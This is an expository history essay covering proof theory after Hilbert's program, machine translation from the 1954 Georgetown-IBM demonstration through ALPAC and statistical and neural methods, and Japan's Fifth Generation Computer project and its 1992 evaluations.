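Gentzen's work on logic itself had a wider influence. His dissertation introduced the *sequent calculus*, a set of rules for deriving conclusions from lists of assumptions. One rule, the *cut*, corresponds to using a lemma A, which is proved, used to derive the conclusion, and then dropped. Gentzen showed that a mechanical procedure can remove every cut from a proof in pure logic. The new proof can be enormously longer, but every formula in it is part of the assumptions or the conclusion. Pure logic is therefore consistent, because a contradiction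 has no parts that could start such a proof.

### Proof mining

Removing cuts from a proof also reveals information that was hidden in it. *Herbrand's theorem*, from a 1930 dissertation written as part of Hilbert's program, concerns proofs that something with a certain property exists. In Avigad's formulation, if every assumption in such a proof is a claim about all objects, the proof yields a finite list of candidates, at least one of which has the property.

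For example, a familiar argument shows that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. If √2^√2 is rational, take a = b = √2. If it is irrational, take a = √2^√2 and b = √2, which gives a^b = 2. The argument narrows the search to two pairs but does not determine which one works.

From the 1950s Kreisel proposed using the methods of Hilbert's school to find out what a proof shows besides the truth of its theorem. Logicians now call this *proof mining*. For example, Roth's theorem states that certain irrational numbers have only finitely many unusually good approximations by fractions. In 1989 Horst Luckhardt applied Herbrand's theorem to a proof of it and obtained a smaller upper bound on the number of these approximations than Harold Davenport and Klaus Roth had found in 1955. Since the 1990s Ulrich Kohlenbach and others have extracted numerical bounds from proofs in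 analysis, often with a method that Gödel published in 1958 for turning proofs into computable functions.

Herbrand's theorem became useful in computing sooner. In 1965 J. Alan Robinson used it to develop *resolution*, a rule of inference simple enough for a computer to apply quickly. Resolution later became the basis of Prolog, a language in which programmers state facts and rules and the computer derives answers.

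### The decision problem and computability

Hilbert's school also wanted a mechanical method for determining whether any given formula of first-order logic is logically valid. Finding such a method was called the *decision problem*. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there is", where the last two range over individual objects. During the 1920s Bernays, Ackermann and others solved special cases of the problem.

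Gödel's completeness theorem, which he proved shortly before his incompleteness theorems, gives a partial method for deciding whether a first-order formula is valid. Every valid formula has a proof, so a machine that lists all possible proofs will eventually confirm any valid formula. If the formula is not valid, the machine may run forever without ever showing that no proof exists.

Proving that no mechanical method exists requires a definition that covers all possible methods, whereas proving that one exists takes only an example that everybody recognizes as mechanical. Kurt Gödel gave such a definition in 1934, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each gave another in 1936, and all three turned out to be equivalent. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape, according to a finite table of instructions. He used this definition to prove that no mechanical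 method can solve Hilbert's decision problem.

1. Suppose a machine H could determine, for any machine and any input, whether that machine eventually stops.
2. Build a machine D that takes the code of any machine M and uses H to find out whether M stops when given its own code. If M stops, D runs forever. If M does not stop, D stops.
3. Give D its own code. It stops if and only if it does not stop, so H cannot exist.
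4. For any machine and input, a person can write a logical formula that is valid exactly when the machine stops. A method for deciding validity would therefore do the work of H, so there is no such method.

The definition of computability is probably the program's most widely used byproduct, whether or not the development of computers depended on it. It also allowed Gödel's incompleteness theorem to be stated for all formal systems, which required an exact notion of a mechanical procedure. Gödel had proved the theorem for one variant of the system of *Principia* and its extensions.

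### Reverse mathematics and partial success

Even if finitary reasoning cannot justify all of infinitary mathematics, it might still justify a large part. *Reverse mathematics*, which Harvey Friedman began in the 1970s, is a way to find out how much. Mathematicians normally derive theorems from axioms, but Friedman noticed that, over a weak base system, a theorem often implies the axiom used to prove it. That axiom is then exactly what the proof requires beyond the base system. A large share of ordinary theorems match one of five systems of increasing strength.

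The second-weakest system, WKL₀, adds *weak König's lemma* to the base system. The lemma states that every infinite tree whose branches are sequences of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. We can follow such a path by always taking a side that continues without end, since at least one side does at every fork. But identifying that side may require checking infinitely many branches, so the lemma is not finitary.

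In *Partial Realizations of Hilbert’s Program* (1988), Simpson used WKL₀ to argue that much of Hilbert's plan is feasible. He accepted Tait's identification of finitary mathematics with PRA. Friedman had proved that WKL₀ is *conservative* over PRA for statements of the form

for every x there is a y such that A(x, y),

where x and y are whole numbers and a finite calculation can check A. This means that whenever WKL₀ proves such a statement, PRA proves it too, without weak König's lemma or any infinite set. PRA also supplies a simple function that computes a suitable y from x. Sieg later gave an explicit procedure for converting the proofs, and PRA can verify that it works. This matters because a reduction that itself relied on infinite sets would not have satisfied Hilbert.

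WKL₀ proves a good deal of standard mathematics, including these theorems:

- A continuous function on a closed, bounded rectangle has a maximum value and an integral.
- A differential equation y′ = f(x, y) with continuous f has a solution near its starting point.
- The Hahn–Banach theorem, a basic tool for extending linear functions, holds for separable Banach spaces, a class of spaces, many of them infinite-dimensional, in which a countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point.
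- Every countable field has an essentially unique algebraic closure, a larger field in which all its polynomial equations have solutions.

The reduction guarantees that any conclusion about whole numbers, of the form above, that follows from these theorems in WKL₀ also has a finitary proof. A number theorist can therefore prove such a result using contour integration, a technique from the calculus of complex numbers, and know that an elementary proof exists. PRA does not prove the theorems themselves, and most of them cannot be stated in it directly.

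The textbook proof of the differential equation theorem relies on the Ascoli lemma, which requires ACA₀, the next system stronger than WKL₀. Simpson tried and failed to show that the theorem itself needs ACA₀, which led him to a more difficult proof in WKL₀. He estimated, from his own judgment rather than a count, that at least 85% of existing mathematics fits in WKL₀ or in other systems that reduce to PRA in the same way. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, offers some support with the weaker claim that most of classical analysis fits in theories conservative over first-order arithmetic or parts of it.

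Simpson answered several objections to calling this a partial realization of Hilbert's program. One was that many standard theorems lie outside WKL₀, and some proofs inside it are much harder than the usual ones. He replied that Gödel's theorem makes the gaps unavoidable, and that Hilbert had admired Karl Weierstrass's reconstruction of calculus, which also made proofs harder. Another objection was that he was validating theorems one at a time. Simpson answered that whole branches of mathematics follow once WKL₀ has a few key theorems, though he admitted that his procedure is less sweeping than Hilbert's plan. He also conceded that the reduction does not make anyone more confident that infinitary proofs are formally correct. He argued that it is valuable because it shows that their finitary conclusions are true of the real world.

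Two further difficulties are harder to answer. First, if Parsons is right that finitary reasoning excludes exponentiation, a reduction to PRA is not yet a reduction to finitary mathematics. Second, Hilbert valued infinite methods partly because they shorten proofs, but Patrick Caldon and Aleksandar Ignjatović found in 2005 that proofs in WKL₀ are not significantly shorter than proofs in a fragment of ordinary arithmetic without infinite sets.

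Simpson's results recover much of the mathematics Hilbert wanted to protect, so it is fair to call them a partial realization of his program. They do not end the debate, as Hilbert had intended to do, because a sceptic can still reject whatever lies outside the reduction. Simpson denies that Gentzen's proof contributes to Hilbert's program at all, since induction up to ε₀ is not finitary. Zach counts Gentzen's work as an advance because he thinks Hilbert's fundamental aim was to study mathematical reasoning mathematically. By that standard the program has flourished for a century, but Hilbert had promised a finitary consistency proof for all of classical mathematics.

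## Machine translation from the 1954 demonstration to the statistical revival

Hilbert's program ended with a theorem, but nobody proved that machine translation was impossible. US government agencies largely stopped funding research on it after a committee compared its results with human translators' work. Other researchers reached the goal decades later by different methods.

Most people first heard of machine translation in January 1954, when an IBM 701 computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, led the project with Cuthbert Hurd of IBM. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the machine produced a translation every six or seven seconds.

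The 1954 system had six rules and 250 dictionary entries, which were whole words, stems or endings. Hutchins explains in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the dictionary held only what the chosen sentences needed. Most of these sentences were short statements about organic chemistry, such as "Processing improves the quality of crude oil." About a dozen were longer and more general. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a second clause.

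Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents, and numerical codes determined the choice between them. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle":

1. The program splits *ugla* into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*.
2. The stem carries the code 121, an instruction to check the code of whatever comes next.
3. The ending *-a* carries the code 222, which selects the second meaning, "angle". The ending *-ya* leads to "coal" instead.

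Some of the codes worked only because Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin knew which sentences the program would translate. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them using a code on the word just before the verb. That word is the subject in "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", but in "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry" it is "compounds", although the subject is "science". Hutchins concludes that a bigger dictionary would have let the system translate more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns, but that nobody could have extended the system to general text.

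Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), also quotes his forecast that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation might well be a reality in important areas of several languages. He thought that translating scientific and technical literature might require as many as a hundred rules. Plumb (1954) reported in the *New York Times* that Hurd expected a purpose-built translating machine within three to five years.

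The demonstration won Georgetown about $400,000 from the Central Intelligence Agency over three years and nearly $1.5 million after that. The new team of more than twenty researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. Dostert had therefore extrapolated his forecast from a method that his own group dropped as soon as it tried to extend the work. By then the publicity had helped start projects at other American universities, in Europe and in the Soviet Union.

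### Dictionaries, rules and ambiguity

The first full-sized systems used large bilingual dictionaries to replace each Russian word with one or more English equivalents, then rearranged the result using some rules for word order. Hutchins (2005) writes in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that the rules attached to individual words became too complex and ad hoc, so researchers turned to programs that first worked out the grammar of the whole sentence.

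Even with better grammar, programs still had trouble choosing the right meaning of a word. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of a US advisory committee, reproduces four programs' translations of one Russian article on space biology. One program wrote "cages of different fabrics" for "cells of different tissues", because the Russian word for "cell" also means "cage" and the word for "tissue" also means "fabric". Another called guinea pigs "maritime piglets", a nearly literal translation of the Russian name. A third printed alternatives, such as "onion/bow" and "state/condition/position", and left the reader to choose.

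The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had hired in 1951 to survey the field's prospects, thought that researchers underestimated how much of this problem remained. A twenty-word sentence whose words average two meanings each has tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program leaves only four words undecided, with three meanings each, the number falls to 81 and the work seems almost finished. But he expected the last part to take many times the effort of the first, and some of it to be impossible. He estimated that existing methods left at least five or six ambiguous words in an average sentence from a Russian scientific article.

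### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, supported this view with one short example. A little boy is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." The argument runs as follows:

1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and most languages have different words for the two.
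2. Readers choose the playpen at once, because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a writing pen.
3. These sizes are not in the story, and no dictionary or grammar of the time supplied them.
4. A program that has only the text and such rules therefore can't make the choice, however much of the text it takes into account.
5. A programmer could add a special rule for this sentence, but the rule would be useless for the next one.

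In step 4, Bar-Hillel was answering Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver had suggested that enough neighbouring words would always settle a word's meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who also use their own knowledge. Recording which words tend to occur together would not help either. A program that associated "pen" with "inkstand" would choose the writing tool both in "The pen was in the inkstand", where that is correct, and in "The inkstand was in the pen", where it is wrong.

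His colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. Even that would not be enough, because people know countless things they have never stored. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five and fewer than nine. People draw such inferences when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

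Bar-Hillel admitted that sentences like this might be rare in scientific writing, and that a whole article might have none. But if they occur at all, a person has to check the output before anyone can call it as good as a human translation. He wanted researchers to accept this and build partly automatic systems, which he thought were within reach. Two years later he was more pessimistic, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

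Bar-Hillel was right that translators use facts that are not in the text, and this explains much of what went wrong over the following decades. His claim that no "imaginable" program could choose the right meaning was weaker, because it assumed that people would have to write down the facts and the rules of inference themselves.

### The ALPAC inquiry

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on behalf of the three government agencies that funded the research. In April 1964 the academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The other members were the psychologist John B. Carroll, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, the linguist Eric Hamp (who joined after Charles Hockett resigned), and two former machine translation researchers, David Hays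 and Anthony Oettinger. Both had lost faith in the field's progress, and Oettinger (1963) had already agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

ALPAC first asked whether anyone needed machine translation. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. The government was spending roughly $13 million a year on translation, and by the committee's count it had spent $20 million in ten years on machine translation and related research.

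To measure quality, Carroll compared three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated 144 sentences each for intelligibility, on a scale from 1 to 9. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant readers could work out the general idea after considerable study. To test what the translation had missed or distorted, the students also read an accurate version after each sentence and judged how much they learned from it. The ranking was the same. Eighteen readers of Russian gave similar results.

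Machine translation was also slow. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division ran the main working system, and its documents took 109 days on average, mostly because people had to edit the output and put the pages together. JPRS guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. On cost, ALPAC had these figures:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | ALPAC's rating of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators, Air Force | $40 | Good |
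| Machine translation with human editing, Air Force | $36, without overhead or equipment | Fair |
| Outside contractors, Air Force | $33 | Fair to good |
| JPRS | About $22 | Fair |

Unedited output cost only $7.63, but it took people longer to read. ALPAC estimated that each reader lost 0.08 hours per 1,000 words, worth 80 cents at $10 an hour. With N readers, the saving over JPRS was

$21.60 − $7.63 − $0.80 × N,

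which turns into a loss at the eighteenth reader. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations. The 80 cents came from Carroll's finding that unedited output took twice as long to read. ALPAC also cited a study by the American Institutes for Research in which readers were only 21% slower, and with that figure the saving would last beyond sixty readers. Still, readers in that study understood much less of the unedited text, a loss that the formula leaves out. ALPAC's conclusion about cost probably stands for widely read documents, but it is less secure than the formula suggests.

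ALPAC defined machine translation as producing a useful translation from source text without human editing. By that definition, general scientific text had never been machine translated, and there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" that it would be. Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, told the committee that he agreed about the present but was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, though nobody could say when.

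The committee recommended spending in two areas. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which explicitly included experiments in translation. Agencies should support this work as science, the committee said, and not judge it by its use to translators. The second was practical improvement of translation, for example through better reference works, faster production and tests of machine aids. Other members of the academy feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics too, so Pierce later suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on that field.

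### Criticism and consequences

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to call for basic research and machine aids. His main complaint is that it considered only Russian, and only the needs of US scientists and government agencies, when international business was already creating other demands. He also makes several criticisms of the evidence:

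- ALPAC compared the output of general-purpose systems with the more readable sentences of 1954, although Dostert's team had built that system for those sentences.
- Two of the four sampled systems were still experimental, which the report does not mention.
- The $20 million included computer equipment and other research, and US work on machine translation may have received only $12 to $13 million.
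- In a test of editing machine output, eight translators found it harder than ordinary translation, six about the same and eight easier. The main report quotes one translator's complaint at length.

The first criticism is only partly fair because ALPAC said the 1954 text was simple or selected and called the results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins also lists only the practical recommendations and omits computational linguistics, the first of the two areas. His shorter history says ALPAC found machine translation twice as expensive as human translation, but in ALPAC's figures the edited machine version cost less than staff translation and about 1.7 times as much as JPRS.

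Readers of the ALPAC report went further than the committee had. US government support for machine translation almost disappeared for many years, and researchers were long embarrassed to be interested in the subject. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, counted only a few American institutions with projects. But ALPAC caused only part of the decline. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown's funding stopped in 1963, and Harvard's project closed in 1964. Work at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

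One of the four systems that ALPAC sampled was a forerunner of Systran, developed by Peter Toma after he left the Georgetown project in 1962. The US Air Force installed Systran in 1970, only four years after the ALPAC report, and the Commission of the European Communities followed in 1976. Systran still relied on dictionaries and rules, but many of its users preferred a rough translation immediately to a good one later. Also in 1976, Canada began using Météo, a program from the University of Montreal that translated weather reports. Forecasts have a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence, so most of the ambiguities never came up.

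The early projects also influenced linguistics. Programs that analysed sentences under explicit grammars found several structures in sentences that people read in only one way, and linguists had to explain why. ALPAC considered this influence by far the most important result of the research. Hutchins doubts that many people would still credit machine translation with that much influence, but he notes that Carroll's rating experiment influenced evaluations for years afterwards.

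### IBM's statistical method

Some of Weaver's 1949 ideas came from wartime code-breaking and Claude Shannon's theory of communication. In the late 1980s a group at IBM returned to that approach with faster computers and far more text. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988) presented the work at a conference in Budapest in *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*. Their system, later named Candide, learned from Canadian parliamentary records, which appear in both English and French, without hand-written rules of grammar or meaning.

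The method treats an English sentence *e* as a French sentence that a noisy telephone line has garbled, and searches for the likeliest original *f*. Bayes' rule gives

Pr(*f* | *e*) = Pr(*f*) × Pr(*e* | *f*) / Pr(*e*).

Since Pr(*e*) is the same for every candidate, the best translation is the *f* with the largest product Pr(*f*) × Pr(*e* | *f*). *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown et al., 1990) divides the system into three parts. A *language model* estimates Pr(*f*), how likely the sentence is as French. A *translation model* estimates Pr(*e* | *f*), how likely the English sentence is given the French one. A search procedure looks for the best candidate. The translation model can represent grammar crudely, because the language model gives bad French a low score.

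The program had to infer which words correspond. Suppose the records contained only two pairs, *la maison* / "the house" and *la fleur* / "the flower". At first the program treats all pairings within each pair as equally likely, so *maison* has a 50% chance of producing "house" and a 50% chance of producing "the". But *la* and "the" appear together in both pairs, so *la* becomes the likelier source of "the". When the program recalculates with these new estimates, the chance that *maison* produces "house" rises to 57%, then to 64% in the next round, and approaches 100% with further rounds.

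The group worked mainly from French into English, but the same method can run in the other direction on Bar-Hillel's sentence. In French a writing pen is a *stylo* and a playpen is a *parc*, which usually means a park. Assume that the language model predicts each word from the two words before it, here *dans le* ("in the"), and take these invented probabilities:

| French word | Chance of the word after *dans le* | Chance that it produces "pen" | Product |
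|---|---|---|---|
| *stylo* | 0.0001 | 0.6 | 0.00006 |
| *parc* | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |

The program chooses the writing pen for "The box was in the pen". It would make the same choice for "The ink was in the pen", where it is right, because "box" and "ink" lie outside the two words it uses and so the numbers are the same. Different numbers would make it choose the playpen, but it would then do so for both sentences. This kind of system was therefore still open to Bar-Hillel's objection, even though it translated many ordinary sentences well enough to be useful.

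In an early test on 73 French sentences with a small vocabulary, the IBM group judged 48% of the translations acceptable. By 1993 it had published five increasingly detailed translation models, which allowed for changes in word order and for one word becoming several. Later researchers translated whole phrases instead of single words, and Google Translate launched in 2006 using statistical methods of this kind.

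### Neural translation and the transformer

In 2014 researchers at Google and the University of Montreal trained neural networks to translate sentences. In the first versions, one part of the network turned the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and another part used that list to produce the translation word by word. The fixed length worked badly for long sentences. The Montreal group solved this with *attention*, in which the network calculates how relevant every source word is before producing each word of the translation, and draws most heavily on the relevant ones. Google Translate started switching to neural networks in 2016.

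*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the *transformer*. Earlier networks processed a sentence one word at a time. The transformer uses attention to relate all the words of the source sentence to each other at once, which made training much faster on modern chips. The researchers tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. On the German test it scored 28.4 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations, more than two points above the best earlier result. Nearly all of today's large language models descend from this design.

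Attention lets the numbers that represent "pen" depend on "box", "in" and the word order, but the network must also have learned something about boxes and pens. Networks trained only on translated sentences often still got such cases wrong. Large language models are trained on a much wider range of text, in which people put boxes in rooms and playpens but hardly ever in writing pens. Without a hand-written encyclopedia, current models translate Bar-Hillel's story correctly and can generate an explanation of the choice based on the sizes of the objects.

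By 2025 the organizers of the field's main annual contest had to look for harder material, and subtitled their report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. In 2026 a general-purpose AI model can turn a Russian scientific paper into fluent, mostly accurate English within minutes. This is what ALPAC meant by machine translation, and it came about sixty years after Dostert's deadline. Yngve's forecast has held up better than Dostert's or Bar-Hillel's. Quality is still lower for languages with little written text, and publishers, courts and hospitals often have a person check translations where a mistake would be serious. Bar-Hillel's practical advice to keep a human editor is still sound for those texts.

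## Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project, 1982 to 1992

Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that a translating machine would need a universal encyclopedia and a way to draw inferences from it. About twenty years later, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set out to develop computers that could store large bodies of knowledge and reason over them, and translation was one of the intended uses. The planners called these computers the "fifth generation" because they would follow machines built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large-scale integrated circuits.

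A committee from universities, industry and government began planning the project in 1979 and held well over a hundred meetings. Its organizers presented the plan at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. In 1982 the government and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an outline of the committee's proposals by Koichi Furukawa, a former deputy director of ICOT's research centre.

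The committee wanted a prototype with 1,000 processors working in parallel at a speed of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. LIPS stands for logical inferences per second, the usual speed measure for logic-programming systems, and one inference is roughly one use of an if-then rule. Large computers of the time managed no more than 100,000 LIPS, according to the magazine COMPUTE! (1983), so the plan required at least a thousandfold increase in ten years. The work had three stages:

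| Stage | Fiscal years | Aim | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982 to 1984 | Basic technologies | About 8 billion yen |
| Intermediate | 1985 to 1988 | Small and medium subsystems | About 22 billion yen |
| Final | 1989 to 1992 | Complete prototype | About 24.6 billion yen |

MITI paid for the whole project. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. The final stage took four years instead of the planned three.

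Early accounts of the plan also mentioned recognizing continuous speech with 95% accuracy and translating between Japanese and English with 90% accuracy. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, who had spoken at the 1981 conference, later said that the first report included a vision of knowledge engineering "for political reasons", and that the public mistook this vision for the final targets. He has a point, since the committee set testable numerical targets only for the prototype. But the organizers had presented the vision to an international audience, so the public's mistake was understandable.

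### Were commercial products a goal?

In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" without producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Watkins reproduces the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) reply in *Japan's technology policy* that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". They argue that the government funded basic research to benefit the international community, and that the project succeeded at that.

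The planning documents support Nakamura and Shibuya on the question of products. Furukawa's outline lists technologies and a prototype but no commercial products. It also describes a debate about shifting national computer projects from catching up with foreign industry to making scientific contributions, and the risks of doing so. Furukawa wrote in 1993, when the organizers had a reason to play down commercial aims, but his account matches a 1982 report by Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist. In that report, quoted in Shapiro (1992), he understood the project's aims to be original research, results open to the world, greater prestige for Japan, and integrated systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade".

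The project aimed to build systems suitable for the main applications of the 1990s, and such systems would need users. The first overview report in the 1981 proceedings, Moto-oka, in *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, was about the social needs that the new computers should meet. Shapiro recalled that supporters had hoped to see commercial applications well on their way after ten years. Commercial success was therefore a hope, and probably one reason why a trade ministry paid for the project, but the project never set it as a target. The press was wrong to treat the lack of products as a broken promise, though it was fair to ask whether anyone wanted the technology.

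### The bet on logic programming

ICOT's two aims were knowledge processing and parallel computing, which most researchers pursued separately. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, calls logic programming the "central working hypothesis" that connected them. Logic programs consist of facts and rules, as in Prolog, which makes them suited to stored knowledge. They also seemed to suit parallel machines, because the rules specify what is true and mostly leave open the order in which to work it out. Kazuhiro Fuchi, director of ICOT's research centre, stressed logic as the key to parallel architecture in *The direction the FGCS Project will take* (Fuchi, 1983).

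The project started with Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille had developed in 1972 with help from Robert Kowalski. Here is a small Prolog program:

```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(ann, carl).
parent(carl, dora).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first three lines are facts, such as "Ann is a parent of Bob". The fourth is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Suppose a user enters `grandparent(ann, Who)` to ask for Ann's grandchild.

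1. Prolog looks for a child of Ann. It finds Bob first and sets Y to `bob`.
2. It looks for a child of Bob and finds none.
3. It *backtracks*, which means that it returns to its last choice, undoes it and tries the next possibility. Y is now `carl`.
4. Carl has a child, Dora, so the answer is `Who = dora`.

A parallel machine could investigate Bob and Carl at the same time. But backtracking is awkward when many processes run at once and exchange results. If one process sends others the value `bob` for Y and then backtracks, they all have to undo whatever they did with that value. Some actions, such as printing a page, can't be undone, and ICOT wanted to use its language to write a whole operating system, which would have to perform such actions. Shapiro left backtracking out of his concurrent version of Prolog to avoid these complications, according to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner,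 Leuschel and colleagues, 2022).

In April 1983 an ICOT group began designing a *kernel language*, KL1, as the common layer between the parallel hardware and all the software. The Japanese computer scientist Kazunori Ueda describes the work in his lecture "Making languages" (Ueda (2018), in *言語をつくる*). In October the group invited Shapiro and two British researchers, Keith Clark and Steve Gregory, to Tokyo. Shapiro read the draft requirements and said, "Too many good features." The group then looked for the smallest set of constructs that would turn logic programming into an expressive concurrent language. In December 1984 Ueda proposed Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). ICOT adopted it in early 1985 as the basis of KL1, which added ways to assign processes to processors and protect them from each other.

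In GHC the family program looks like this:

```
parent(ann, Y)  :- true | Y = bob.
parent(ann, Y)  :- true | Y = carl.
parent(carl, Y) :- true | Y = dora.
grandparent(X, Z) :- true | parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

Each line is a clause. The part before the vertical bar is the *guard*, a test that must succeed before the system may use the clause. Here the guard is always `true`. The two conditions in the last line run as separate processes, and the second waits until the first has given Y a value. The first two clauses both fit Ann, so the system picks one and *commits* to it, permanently discarding the other. If it picks Carl, it finds Dora. If it picks Bob, the second process finds no clause that fits, and the computation fails although a correct answer exists.

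Committing does no harm when either choice is acceptable, for example when a program combines messages from two users and may take them in any order. Operating systems do a lot of this kind of work. In a search problem, however, the programmer has to write code that keeps track of the alternatives, which Prolog already did automatically. Ueda published a method for this in 1986.

### What Prolog users lost

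David H. D. Warren, who had written the first Prolog compiler, thought ICOT's choice of KL1 was wrong for most users. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, he called KL1 "considerably weaker than Prolog" because it has no built-in search for solutions, though he granted that it coordinates processes better. He considered it too low-level for most programmers and too high-level to be an efficient base for other languages. He also regretted that programmers had to write parallel algorithms explicitly, when a system could find much of the parallelism in a logic program by itself.

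Warren had a stake in the question because his group in Bristol had built Andorra-I, a parallel system that extends Prolog and contains the core of GHC, so it offered both search and committed choice. Another evaluation, *Report on FGCS Project*, declined to criticize KL1 on these grounds and left open whether systems like Andorra would work on truly large problems.

Körner and colleagues side mostly with Warren. They write that when the project left Prolog, it lost an essential part of the language's elegance and functionality, and arguably some of the project's impact. Researchers in Europe and the United States did most of the later work on parallel Prolog, and two Prolog systems still in use, SICStus and Ciao, grew out of it. Keeping Prolog would probably have brought ICOT more users among researchers, but it is less clear that industry would have followed, since parallel Prolog did not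 catch on there either.

### What ICOT delivered

According to Ueda, ICOT started with about 40 researchers and later had about 100. Michard counted about 200 people in 1992, including some foreign visitors. Warren wrote that most of the researchers were on three-year assignments from computer companies and that ICOT could not hand-pick the majority, which he saw as a handicap for advanced research. But the assignments also sent several hundred trained people back to Japanese companies.

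By 1992 ICOT had built a family of parallel inference machines. They passed 100 million LIPS, the lower end of the target range, but the largest had 512 processors instead of the planned 1,000. In 1989 the number had been only 64, which a critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1989) called "quite a step down". ICOT had also written an operating system, PIMOS, almost entirely in KL1, along with programs for circuit design, molecular biology, legal reasoning and theorem proving. Some of these programs ran nearly twice as fast when the number of processors doubled. ICOT did not deliver a machine that could converse freely in everyday language.

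Hardly anyone outside the project could use the software, because it ran properly only on ICOT's own machines. Ordinary commercial processors were by then about as fast as ICOT's earlier workstations.

### The evaluations of June 1992

On 3 June 1992 ICOT held a closed workshop in a Tokyo hotel, where ten overseas researchers had ten minutes each to assess the project. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) names Fuchi as chair and describes the foreign guests as people who had "cooperated and encouraged this ten-year project". Shapiro, one of the speakers, compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" on two MITI officials. In his account, members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for more years of funding. As far as he knew, nobody had coordinated the talks, so he acknowledged that the speakers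 might be right.

Shapiro thought ICOT had reached its technological goals, but he and other supporters had expected ten years to show "beyond doubt" that logic programming was the better approach. The applications showed its practicality, "but not its conclusive superiority". One reason was that little time remained for applications once the machines and basic software were ready. He thought the more important reason was that ICOT had developed the applications in an artificial setting. He wanted people who needed an application to develop it themselves, and proposed grants of about 10 million yen a year to some 50 outside groups.

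His distinction between practicality and superiority explains why insiders and outsiders saw the same results differently. A circuit-design program that runs well in KL1 shows that KL1 is practical for circuit design. To persuade a company to switch, ICOT would have had to show superiority by beating the best conventional program on a task the company cared about. Clark, despite what he called his vested interest, told ICOT that some of its claims were true "but as yet unproven in the eyes of the world outside Japan" (Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*).

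Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, was much more favourable and called the project "an outstanding success". He described four ways to judge it:

- An accountant would compare the results with the 1981 plan. Bibel considered this meaningless for basic research, but he believed the project had met all its core milestones and dropped some less central topics.
- A journalist would compare them with public expectations, which were exaggerated.
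- An economist would measure the economic impact, which was "probably close to zero", and would have to call the project a total failure for the time being.
- A scientist would ask how the world differed from one without the project. Bibel chose this standard.

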